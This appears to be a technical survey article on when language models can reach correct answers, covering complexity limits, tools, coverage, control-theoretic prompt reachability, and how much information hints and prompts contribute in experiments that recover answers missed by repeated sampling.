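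Sometimes the model lacks a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning. Suppose someone draws a 128-bit password at random after the model's training, and the prompt contains no clue to it. The model's probabilities for all the possible passwords add up to at most one, so on average it gives the correct one a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Sampling could in principle produce the password, but no feasible number of samples would make that likely.

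Ordinary facts are easier to guess. Wu, Xuan and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters 2,048 attempts at each question in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It solved 38.6% of them, compared with 94.7% of the science problems in SciBench, probably because it lacked the knowledge SimpleQA requires. The 38.6% may overstate what the model knows, because a few hundred guesses at a year will almost certainly include the right one if only 50 years are plausible.

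### Answers that depend on too much computation

A model may have all the information it needs and still be unable to carry out the calculation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute each token by passing data through a fixed number of layers. Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Writing out the reasoning removes this limit because each new token becomes input for the next. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), T intermediate steps allow about T operations in sequence.

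*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs about which problems transformers can solve. If a transformer stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input, and answers immediately, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.) About log n tokens of reasoning do not take the model beyond TC⁰. If the length of the reasoning can grow as a polynomial in n, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that reasoning whose length grows in proportion to the input already helps with inherently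 sequential problems.

These results are incomplete because, as of August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote, nobody had proved that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, although most theorists believe it is. Claims about particular tasks often depend on similar unproven beliefs. For instance, *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, a transformer without written reasoning can't determine in general whether two points in a graph are connected.

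The theorems also concern inputs of every length, so they don't show that s is zero on any particular question. Whether two points are connected is a yes-or-no question, and a model that cannot compute the answer may still guess it half the time. Ten attempts would then include a correct answer on 99.9% of the questions. The limit would show up in the model's accuracy, which would be no better than chance, but not in pass@k. Guessing helps much less on tasks with many possible answers. *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain of reasoning can be as effective as exponentially many short ones.

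Experiments support this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written reasoning improved results only on P-complete tasks, which theorists believe cannot be done quickly in parallel, and gave no benefit on tasks in TC⁰. It also cites an older experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics questions fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to answer without intermediate steps.

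Written reasoning helps only if it fits within the token limit. A model limited to 16,384 tokens can't write out ten million checks, but it may not need to. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time takes ten million steps, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the result in one line. When the limit rules out a method, the answer is out of practical reach only if the model has no shorter method and little chance of guessing the answer.

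### What tools add

A model with access to a tool can get around both problems. It can look up a missing fact, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did on another FrontierMath problem, or hand a long calculation to a computer. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools enlarge what a model can produce. Their argument uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes up again:

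1. The task is to give the oracle's output for some input x.
2. A model that can call the oracle gets the string and copies it into its response. Let p be the probability that it produces this response.
3. The same model without the oracle has to guess the string, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Its probability of producing the response is p × 2⁻ᵐ.
4. For any threshold ε between these two values, the response is within reach with the tool and out of reach without it.

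With p = 0.5 and m = 20, the probability drops from one half to about 1 in 2 million. This part of the proof is sound, but it shows less than Lin and Xu say. They describe the tool as making the impossible possible, but in their own calculation the probability without the tool is small and positive. Their claim that a model loses nothing by having a tool, because it can always choose not to use it, holds only for strict reachability. Every call to the tool takes probability away from responses that don't use it, and some of those may fall below the threshold.

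In the paper's second theorem, a problem-solving strategy is feasible if the model can carry it out within a token budget, which includes the tokens sent to and from the tool. A program that loops over N cases takes a few dozen tokens however large N is, while going through the cases in words takes at least N tokens. So for any budget, there is some N for which the program fits but working through the cases in words does not. The theorem compares strategies, so it leaves open whether a model without tools could get the same answer by a shortcut.

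Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter and compared it with the plain Qwen3-8B on 512 very hard competition problems, with 256 attempts per problem. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the Python version and 1.8% only by the plain version. The Python version did better even on problems that a standard algorithm could not settle, where it often used code to test a conjecture before working out the argument. But only the Python version had received the extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the training. This makes the result weaker evidence for the theorems than it seems.

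### The coverage principle

Repeated sampling can only find good responses to which the model already gives enough probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this exact for best-of-N, the method of drawing N responses and keeping the best one. They use "coverage" in a different sense from the share of questions solved. Let π be a reference source of good responses, such as an expert, and let π̂ be the model. Draw a question x, and a response y from the reference. The coverage profile is

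Cov_N = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N )

Cov_N is the chance that a response drawn from the reference is at least N times less likely to come from the model than from the reference. Despite the name, a low value is good. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that with about N attempts, best-of-N falls short of the reference by roughly Cov_N.

In an invented example, an expert has one correct solution to each question and always writes it. A model writes that solution with probability 0.1 on a third of the questions, 0.001 on another third and 0.00001 on the rest, and it never produces any other correct solution. The model is therefore 10, 1,000 or 100,000 times less likely than the expert to write the solution, depending on the question.

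| N | Cov_N | Share of questions that best-of-N fails to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A model that had correct solutions of its own, unlike the expert's, would do better than these figures suggest.

Progress in training is usually measured by a model's average error in predicting the next token, which reflects the average logarithm of π/π̂. Best-of-N depends on how often that ratio is very large, which an average can hide. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that the average error fell steadily during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the average error did.

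Small errors in token probabilities can compound over a long response, as errors do over a long chain of steps. If the model gives each token of a good 5,000-token solution a probability 1% lower than the reference does, the reference is more than 10²¹ times as likely as the model to produce that solution. In the graph task, the total prediction error grew in proportion to the length of the response, but the coverage profile did not. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve this in general if the model can represent the true distribution of its training data and the data contain good responses to the task reasonably often. In practice nobody can check the coverage profile directly, because the true distribution is unknown.

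Later training by reinforcement learning has a similar requirement, since it rewards correct responses that the model has sampled. Lin and Xu drew eight responses per problem during training. On a problem with s = 0.001, eight responses include a correct one only 0.8% of the time, and otherwise there is nothing correct to reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues are more cautious here than about best-of-N. They say that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for this kind of training, but that the connection is less well understood.

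## What counts as recovering an answer by prompting

When thousands of attempts at a question have failed, the obvious next step is to change the prompt, which may raise the success probability s. Taken literally, the claim that no prompt can recover the answer is almost never true, though people sometimes conclude this after several wordings fail.

### A claim about every prompt

If s(u) is the probability of success when the text u is added to the question, then "no prompt can recover the answer" means that s(u) stays below some small threshold for every u. A single counterexample refutes this claim, and counterexamples are easy to write. If the answer to a contest problem is 204, the prompt "The answer is 204. Write it down." will get it from almost any model. If the verifier requires a full solution, the prompt can include a known correct solution for the model to copy. The claim holds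 only when the model can't copy the answer either, for example because an output grammar forbids it.

For the same reason, some prompt nearly always recovers the answer, and we learn just as little about the model from this. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove an extreme version of it in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*. In most modern transformers, each layer works on a rescaled copy of its input and adds the result to the original. The rescaling limits how much the layer can add, but the original can be any size, so for any desired output of the layer, some input produces exactly that output. Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2, an old model, to reproduce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that it could not have seen in training.

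The proof assumes the user can feed the network any numbers. An ordinary prompt consists of tokens, each represented by a fixed list of numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, can produce every output, so being able to produce an output isn't a sign of ability.

A useful claim therefore has to limit what the prompt may contain. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) includes such a limit by defining an outcome as reachable if some sequence of admissible interventions leads to it. What a failure shows then depends on which interventions count as admissible.

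### The control theory of prompting

That definition comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with inputs. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues were early to apply it to language models, in *Taming AI Bots* (2023). They argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with small probability, and introduced "almost certain reachability" as a stronger requirement.

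*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) counts an output y as reachable from a text x if some prompt of at most L tokens, placed before x, makes the model continue x with y. The reachable set for length L contains all such outputs. The paper assumes greedy decoding, so each prompt either works or doesn't. Under this definition, y can't be written directly into the output, but the prompt can mention it.

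"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts that would make a model produce the token that actually came next. With up to ten prompt tokens, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on each of three models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. It reached a model's 75 top-ranked tokens at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. But when targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. The other 54% may still be reachable, since the search could have missed a prompt that works.

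They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. If the text x moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of L tokens can correct it, and the correctable distance grows in proportion to L. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that longer prompts expand the range of outputs attention layers can reach. The proof covers only one layer, so it doesn't show which answers a whole model can be steered to.

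These models are now outdated, and we could infer little about problem-solving from the 97% figure even if it held for current ones. The search was given the target token and adjusted the prompt until the model produced it. The prompt could also hold far more information than was needed to specify the target. One bit is the information in a choice between two options, and Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which is 2¹⁶. Specifying one token therefore takes 16 bits, while a ten-token prompt can hold 160. A solution to a hard problem may need thousands of tokens in the right order, and finding a separate prompt for each of them requires already having the solution.

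### Sampling the prompts

Later work has tested whole responses. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality. A separate program scored each story's formality from 0 to 1, and the next user message included feedback on whether the story was too formal or too informal. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the range.

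Cheng and colleagues drew prompts at random from a chosen distribution instead of searching for the best one. They divided the scores into N bins and proved how many draws, m, are likely to hit every bin that has probability at least p. The chance that all m draws miss a given one of these bins is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. With 10 bins and p = 0.05, 104 draws bring this below 5%.

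Amo Alonso and Pavone write that no admissible sequence of interventions can reach the scores that Gemma3-4B missed. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that these scores have a probability below p under the prompts sampled, so a rare prompt might still reach them. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees don't carry over to another distribution of prompts, and they checked by hand that some input could reach the requested scores.

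### Four kinds of prompt

Limits on the length or distribution of prompts still don't account for what the prompt's author had to know, which matters most for problem-solving. An example is the question "What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13?"

| Kind of prompt | What its author must know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction | Nothing about the question | "Work step by step and check your result." |
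| Rewording | The question | "Divide 7¹⁰⁰ by 13. What is left over?" |
| Hint about method | Something about how to solve it | "Use Fermat's little theorem." |
| Dictated answer | The answer | "The answer is 9." |

If a general instruction or a rewording that adds no hints produces the correct answer, the person asking didn't need to know the answer to write the prompt. The model could already solve the question, and the original prompt was poor at eliciting the solution. If the prompt states the answer, a correct response shows only that the model can copy. A hint about method is harder to judge because the person who wrote it supplied part of the solution and the model supplied the rest.

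The wording of a prompt doesn't always show whether it only restates the question or also gives away part of the solution. "Find 7¹⁰⁰ modulo 13, noting that 7¹² leaves remainder 1" looks like a rewording but gives away the main step. Someone who knows the solution can also write twenty rewordings that contain no hints, see which one works, and report only that one.

A cue, by contrast, adds facts that rule out all but one of several valid answers. If the question asks for a prime between 20 and 30 and the answer key accepts only 29, adding "greater than 25" rules out 23. This changes the question, so answering the new version correctly doesn't show that the model had failed to solve the old one.

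### What the choice of prompt can contribute

How much of a success can come from knowing which prompt to pick? Suppose there is a list of M prompts, and prompt number i has success probability sᵢ. Someone who picks one at random, with no knowledge of the answer, succeeds with probability

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M

If one of the M prompts on the list has success probability q, the average is at least q/M, because no term is negative. Knowing which prompt to pick therefore multiplies the success probability by at most M. Singling out one item from M takes log₂ M bits, so a person who knows the answer can supply up to log₂ M bits through the choice of prompt alone.

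The bound also limits the number of attempts a search needs. Someone with a verifier but no answer can try each of the M prompts once and will succeed with probability at least q. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same counting argument in statistics. If an analyst's earlier results fit into b bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2ᵇ different sets of results, so reacting to them multiplies the chance of a misleading conclusion by at most 2ᵇ.

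Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, make a similar argument about real hints. Their system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They had added a sentence suggesting induction to one problem and a sentence suggesting analytic geometry to another. They argue that these hints mainly saved computing, since a system with many agents would have assigned one to induction anyway. This is reasonable for standard methods. If induction is one of ten methods anybody would try, the hint reduces the computing needed by at most a factor of ten. The argument would not apply to a hint that named an unusual construction, because nobody would have listed it in advance.

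Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in 100,000 attempts under the plain prompt. Someone who hasn't seen the problem has written a list of 64 one-line hints, each naming a standard technique. An expert who knows the solution picks one, and the success probability rises to 0.32. Picking a hint at random for each attempt would succeed with probability at least 0.32/64 = 0.005. At that rate, about 140 attempts give an even chance of a correct program, compared with about 70,000 under the plain prompt.

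The expert's choice accounts for at most a factor of 64, but the success probability rose 32,000-fold. The remaining factor of at least 500 comes from the list, which anyone could have used. This is a real recovery because the answer was unreachable at a budget of 1,000 under the plain prompt and is easily reachable with the list. If the hint had raised the success probability only to 0.0005, a 50-fold rise, the expert's choice alone could explain all of it, because the other 63 hints might do so badly that the list as a whole is no better than the plain prompt.

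Dictated answers look very different under the same accounting:

| Prompt chosen | Size of list, M | Bits | q | Blind choice succeeds with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 64 techniques | 64 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| "The answer is n", with n from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A 500-token program to copy | 2^8,000 | 8,000 | 1 | about 10^−2,408 |

The middle row fits an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The dictated prompt always works, but choosing blindly from that list amounts to guessing the answer. The guarantee in the last row is too weak to be evidence about the model. The number of bits has to be compared with the size of the answer, because ten bits can specify an entire AIME answer but only a tiny part of a long program.

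### Fixing the list in advance

The list of prompts, or a rule for generating it, must exist before its author knows the answer. Otherwise, someone could write a single prompt that contains the answer, call it a list of one, and report that the choice supplied log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The blind choice can favour more natural prompts. If it picks a given prompt with probability w, its success probability is at least qw, and choosing that prompt deliberately supplies up to log₂(1/w) bits.

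A long prompt may carry little information about the answer. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, where the program may contain a compressed prompt, training data or changes to the weights. Before adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The same program applied to every test question, and the examples in such programs came from separate training data, so the program could provide a lot of information about the task without revealing the answer to any particular test question.

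Counting bits can also help distinguish drawing out an ability from teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, study this for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. They count the bits needed to encode the training answers while the model learns from them, then subtract the bits the trained model would need to encode the same number of new answers. The difference measures how much generalisable information the model absorbed. They note that behaviour alone may not distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one, since both can start from the same score. The same problem arises in prompting, where a thousand failures can be followed by success after a ten-bit hint or after a full reference solution.

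### An automated search for prompts

Suppose a program keeps rewriting the prompt, samples one response to each version, and stops when a verifier accepts one. If the verifier is a proof checker, nobody has to know the answer in advance, and the search is a legitimate way of finding it. The effort it took is measured by the total number of responses sampled. Reporting only the prompt that worked and its success probability makes the answer look much easier to reach than it was.

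If the verifier is an answer key, only someone who already has the answer can run the search. But the key rejects every try until the last, so a search that succeeds within 1,024 tries has only 1,024 possible stopping points. The key therefore contributes at most ten bits of information to the winning prompt, provided that nothing else in the search used it. More detailed feedback can contribute more. Bhargava and colleagues used the target token to decide which changes to the prompt to keep, so the limit in their search was the prompt's whole capacity of 160 bits.

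Researchers can also test the prompt found by the search on new questions whose answers the search did not use. If the prompt helps on those too, it works as a general instruction, however it was found. If it helps only on the original question, it may encode the answer, even if it looks like gibberish to a person.

### A worked example of a similar problem

Whether a worked example is a hint depends on how it was chosen. An example used for every question carries no information about a particular answer. The same is true if a program picks the example whose wording most resembles the question, without seeing the question's solution. If an expert picks one from a bank of 1,000 because it uses the same trick as the question's solution, the example is a hint that carries up to ten bits of information. If the expert writes a new example by changing the numbers in the original problem, the example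 is close to a reference solution, and the model only has to repeat the steps.

Examples in a prompt can change results a great deal even when they don't reveal the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the formality test, a single turn with five examples gave Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B a wider range than five turns of feedback without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the feedback gave the wider range. An experimenter who tried only one method could reach the wrong conclusion about what a model can do.

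### "Try a different approach"

This follow-up contains no information about the question if the user sends it after every response, right or wrong. The experimenter can then grade the final response like any other, including when the model abandons a correct answer.

In practice, people usually send a follow-up message only when the answer is wrong, so the message tells the model that its last answer failed. On a yes-or-no question, this reveals the answer. On a question with four options, three such messages leave only one option. When the answer could be any large integer, ruling out one wrong value reveals almost nothing, so most of the benefit must come from the model trying another method.

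A conversation that continues until the answer is right also uses several attempts. An evaluation should count a first answer and four follow-ups as five attempts. These attempts aren't independent, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply. The fair comparison is with five fresh attempts under the original prompt, checked by the same verifier.

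## Experiments that recover answers repeated sampling missed

Researchers have recovered missed answers by varying a model's attempts more, rearranging the question, and adding hints, some of which contain the whole solution. They need to compare each result with an equal number of new ordinary attempts, because the model will correctly answer some questions in a second batch that it got wrong in the first.

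### Changes that add no information

Independent attempts can all repeat the same mistake. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The program must list every prefix of a word, so "abc" should give "a", "ab" and "abc". The model kept writing a line of code that instead returns an empty string, "a" and "ab", and none of its 16 attempts passed.

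The model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, so a batch of blanked-out responses can fill up side by side, and the software can compare them at each step and push them apart. Lamont and colleagues do this in batches of 16:

1. They describe each unfinished response by a list with one number per token in the vocabulary, namely the highest probability that the token has at any position.
2. For each response after the first, they subtract the part of its list that some combination of the earlier responses' lists can reproduce. The size of the remainder measures how new the response is.
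3. They adjust the response's logits to make the remainder larger. The adjustment shrinks in later steps, and a confidence score discourages incoherent text.

The procedure uses neither the answer nor any fact about the problem, and it added less than 10% to the running time.

Lamont and colleagues pooled eight runs at each of five temperatures, for a total of 640 attempts per problem. Ordinary sampling solved 110 of the 164 problems. The new method solved 113 at the worst of six strengths and 129 at the best, including at least 19 that ordinary sampling had missed. On the prefix problem, 3 of the new method's 16 attempts were correct.

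The pooled figures overstate the method's advantage because ordinary sampling had far fewer than 640 useful attempts. At temperature zero, ordinary sampling repeats one response, and at temperature 2, a batch of 16 solved only 7.7% of the problems. But the method also helped at temperature 1, where ordinary sampling worked best, raising the share of problems solved by a batch of 16 from 42.7% to 51.3%.

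On 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, however, making the attempts differ more found answers sooner but did not find more of them overall. Batches of 16 again did better, solving 87.9% of problems compared with 81.3% at temperature 1, but the number solved when all attempts were pooled fell from 198 to between 192 and 197.

Nobody changed LLaDA's weights or told it anything about the HumanEval problems, so the recovered programs were within its abilities. The experiment doesn't show how rare they were under ordinary sampling, so some might have turned up in another few hundred attempts.

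A longer response limit is another change that gives the model no information about the answer. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the model failed every attempt on 33.1% of the problems. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 10.6%, because many of the apparent failures were responses that had been cut off by the shorter limit.

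### Shuffling the question

When a question has several valid answers, a model may give the same one nearly every time. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested whether models can still produce the others. In their symbolic task, the model assigns five values to five entities, one each, and facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leave exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. They also removed clues from 48 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark until each had two to four solutions. Six open models, from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b, answered each problem 32 times.

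Every model strongly favoured one solution. On symbolic problems with six solutions, if a model chose uniformly among them, the most frequent one would make up about 26% of its valid answers. The actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. Different models often favoured the same solution.

Hou and Tang explain this as an ordered search that stops at the first solution. The models behave as if they start with the entity that has the fewest possible values left and try its values in the order the prompt lists them. On new puzzles where this rule and plain name order predict different answers, the rule matched 26 to 45 percentage points more of the models' answers than name order did. The rule describes only the models' output, not the computation inside the network, and a sizeable share of the answers didn't follow it.

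If the order of the prompt decides which solution comes first, then shuffling the prompt should bring out the others. For each request, Hou and Tang relabelled the values at random and shuffled the facts, then translated the answer back. They measured the spread of the valid answers by

breadth = 1 / (B × Σ q(w)²)

where B is the number of solutions and q(w) is the share of valid answers that give solution w. With four solutions and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, breadth is 1/(4 × 0.52), or 48%. Equal shares give 100%.

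In all six models, shuffling raised breadth by 28 to 43 points on the symbolic task and 13 to 31 points on the logic puzzles, with little loss of valid answers. Telling the model to pick a solution at random changed breadth on the symbolic task by only −3 to +2 points. This fits the explanation, because that instruction doesn't change the order of the prompt.

Shuffling the prompt failed on a calendar task, where the models had to find a meeting time. Five of the six favoured the earliest free slot, which stays the same whatever the order of the prompt. Giving the models a random order in which to try the times broadened their answers by 14 to 53 points, but four models lost too many valid answers. Shuffling the prompt therefore brings out only alternatives that a model missed because of the order of the text.

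### Cues that single out one solution

Hou and Tang also gave the models cues that ruled out all but one valid solution. On symbolic problems with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the rarest solution in only 4 to 10% of requests without a cue. With a cue, the models produced the solution it pointed to in 95 to 100% of requests, however rare that solution had been. Each of two models added later succeeded on all 2,304 of its cued requests.

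A cue also makes the problem easier. Before any facts are given, five values can be assigned to five entities in 120 ways. Fixing one entity leaves 24 ways, fixing two leaves 6, and fixing three leaves 2. Of the 288 cues for the symbolic task, 91 had to fix two or three entities, so the prompt contained up to three-fifths of the answer. With a cue, the model also doesn't have to choose between solutions. Hou and Tang point out that a success shows that the model can reach the solution once the facts single it out, but not that it considered the solution when answering freely.

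Their other experiments suggest that the models didn't depend on this help. Shuffling and simply asking for a different solution both brought out rarer solutions without adding facts. When asked for a different solution, four of the models covered 56 to 75% of the possible solutions in two turns. The evidence from the public planning tasks is more mixed. In 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task, the cued success rate for the rarer answers was within ten points of the rate for the favoured answer. The other five tests were inconclusive or worse.

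None of these solutions was out of reach. A solution with a 4% probability per attempt has a 73% chance of turning up at least once in 32 attempts. The models could already solve the puzzles but kept giving the same valid answer. The study shows that a correct answer can be rare because the model usually gives another valid one, but it didn't test questions on which every attempt fails.

### Concepts written by another model

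Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did test such questions in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 128 attempts at each problem in DeepMath-103K, a large mathematics collection, and selected 1,000 problems that it failed every time. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then read each problem and was told to write up to ten "concepts", such as a relevant theorem or a useful substitution, without solving it. The large model got 128 new attempts at each problem, divided evenly among the concepts, with one concept in each prompt.

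Labiad and colleagues also trained the small model on 10,776 other problems to write better concepts. They rewarded it according to how often the large model succeeded with the best concept on the small model's list. They kept the large model's weights fixed and never gave the small model the answers to the 1,000 test problems.

| Text added to the prompt | Problems solved in 128 new attempts |
|---|---|
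| None | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, such as working backwards | 22.6% |
| Trained model's concepts for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7B model | 39.2% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. The large model solved 19% of these problems with no help. They had been selected because the model failed all 128 of its first attempts, which can happen when the chance of success is small as well as when it is zero. A larger test, with 1,280 new attempts per problem, gave nearly the same estimate, 19.5%. The trained concepts added about 20 points to this baseline. Concepts for the wrong problem added about 5, so roughly 15 of the 20 points depended on the concept being relevant.

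The row for the untrained 32B model is the most informative about what a model can solve unaided, because the same model wrote the concepts and answered the questions. It solved 33.8% of the problems without help from another model or an answer key. It could name useful ideas when asked for a list, but seldom used them when asked to solve the problem directly. The 39.2% also reflects the smaller model's knowledge and what it learned from the training problems.

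Most of the benefit came from trying different ideas. When all 128 attempts used a single concept, drawn at random from the trained model's list, the large model solved 22.7% of the problems. When the attempts were spread over ten concepts, it solved 39.8%, although the average success rate per attempt hardly changed. To see how this can happen, suppose that nine of ten concepts are useless and the tenth gives each attempt a 5% chance of success. Spreading 128 attempts over all ten gives the good concept about thirteen attempts, and at least one of those succeeds 49% of the time. Putting all 128 on one concept chosen at random works only if that concept is the good one, which is 10% of the time.

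The concepts also raised the share solved on a set of olympiad-style problems from 11.3% to 18.6%, while the general hints had no effect. These problems were again chosen because the 32B model had failed them 128 times. With the concepts, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from a different developer, solved 34.3% of the 1,000 DeepMath problems, up from 26.2%.

### Checking the concepts for answers

The trained model might have learned to solve each problem and leak the answer through a concept. Labiad and colleagues had a judge model compare every concept with the correct answer. The judge flagged 0.44% of the concepts, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged concept. Even if the large model solved all of those problems only because of a leak, it would still have solved about 36% of the problems without one.

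The judge checked only whether a concept gave away the final answer, so a concept could reveal much of the method and still pass. One problem is to count the ways to distribute 25 identical balls among five jugglers who can each hold at most seven. The untrained model's concept was to expand the generating function with the multinomial theorem. The trained model's concept gave the polynomial for one juggler, 1 + x + … + x⁷, and the step of raising it to the fifth power, leaving only the calculation. This help is legitimate because it came from a model that didn't have the answer, but a correct solution that relies on it is weaker evidence that the 32B model would have found the method alone.

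The same judge model graded the answers during training and in the final test, so training may have favoured concepts that lead to wrong answers the judge accepts. The results for untrained concepts don't have this problem.

### A gain that came from the cut-off

Labiad and colleagues also repeated the tests of GuidedSampling, an earlier method in which one model suggests concepts to another. The original tests ran ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. At that top-p, the model always picks the most likely token when its probability is at least one half, so the attempts come out much alike. Adding a concept changes the prompt, which restores some of the variety lost to the low top-p.

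They reran both methods on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. GuidedSampling did worse than ordinary sampling in 24 of 25 pairings of concept-writing and answering models, and the differences in pass@50 ranged from −2.2 to +0.1 points. Most of its reported advantage had come from the strict cut-off.

This doesn't make the earlier method useless, because ordinary sampling already solved 89 to 96% of these problems in 50 attempts, which left little to gain. On problems that 100 ordinary attempts had failed to solve, GuidedSampling improved pass@50 by up to 6.8 points under the looser settings, though some pairings got worse. The results on the 1,000 DeepMath problems all use the looser cut-off, so a strict cut-off can't explain them.

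### A ladder of partial solutions

Hints are much more informative when whoever writes them has a reference solution. In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) collected 595 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all of 64 attempts. For each problem, they put the first 20% of the reference solution into the prompt and had the model make eight attempts. Whenever all eight failed, they lengthened the hint, to 40%, 60%, 80% and finally 100%. The model had to complete the solution unless the hint contained all of it, in which case it only had to rephrase it.

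On hard MATH problems, the average success rate rose from 9.1% with no hint to 79.0% with the full solution. The 9.1% can't be the model's unaided success rate on the 595 problems, because new attempts at those succeeded only 0.7% of the time, and 16 attempts per problem solved 4.7% of them. The averages must come from an easier set or a later version of the model. They also don't show how many problems each hint level made solvable.

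A success at the first level is far more informative than one at the fourth, because the first fifth of a solution may only set up the right equation, while the first four-fifths may contain the answer. Some successes will also be due to luck, since each level allows eight more attempts.

Agrawal and colleagues derive a formula that connects hinted and unaided success. Let s and q be the success probabilities under the plain and the hinted prompt. For each correct response to the hinted prompt, divide the probability of that same text under the plain prompt by its probability under the hinted prompt. If r is the average of these ratios, then

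s = q × r

The formula holds because each ratio converts a response's probability with the hint into its probability without it, and the probabilities without the hint add up to s across all correct responses. The formula requires that the hint doesn't make any correct response impossible.

Suppose a hint raises the success rate to 0.5 and the average ratio is 0.0002. Then s, the success rate without the hint, is 0.0001, and 100 attempts without the hint would almost certainly miss the answer. A response that copies the hint has a ratio near zero because the model would hardly ever write that text without the hint. Agrawal and colleagues use the ratio to adjust training on hinted attempts. Estimates of s based on it could be very imprecise, because a few responses that barely use the hint may dominate the average.

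### Hints from a model that reasons at length

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct problems from three recent mathematics contests, with hints from the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a related model that reasons at greater length. They split the reasoning wherever Qwen3-4B-Thinking began to check itself, with phrases such as "let me verify", and added the pieces to the prompt one at a time.

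The Instruct model solved 36 to 50% of the problems without a hint. Of the problems it failed, 23 to 33% needed only the first few pieces of the reasoning as a hint and 33 to 60% needed all of it, although the paper's wording could also mean that these are shares of all the problems. Even the first piece may contain the answer, because a model usually starts to check itself once it has a result.

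Adding more reasoning to the hint didn't always help. After its first success, the model kept succeeding at every longer hint on only 25 to 32% of the problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that certain steps matter more than the amount of reasoning, and that later steps can distract the model. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because a model that is right half the time at every hint length will also alternate between success and failure.

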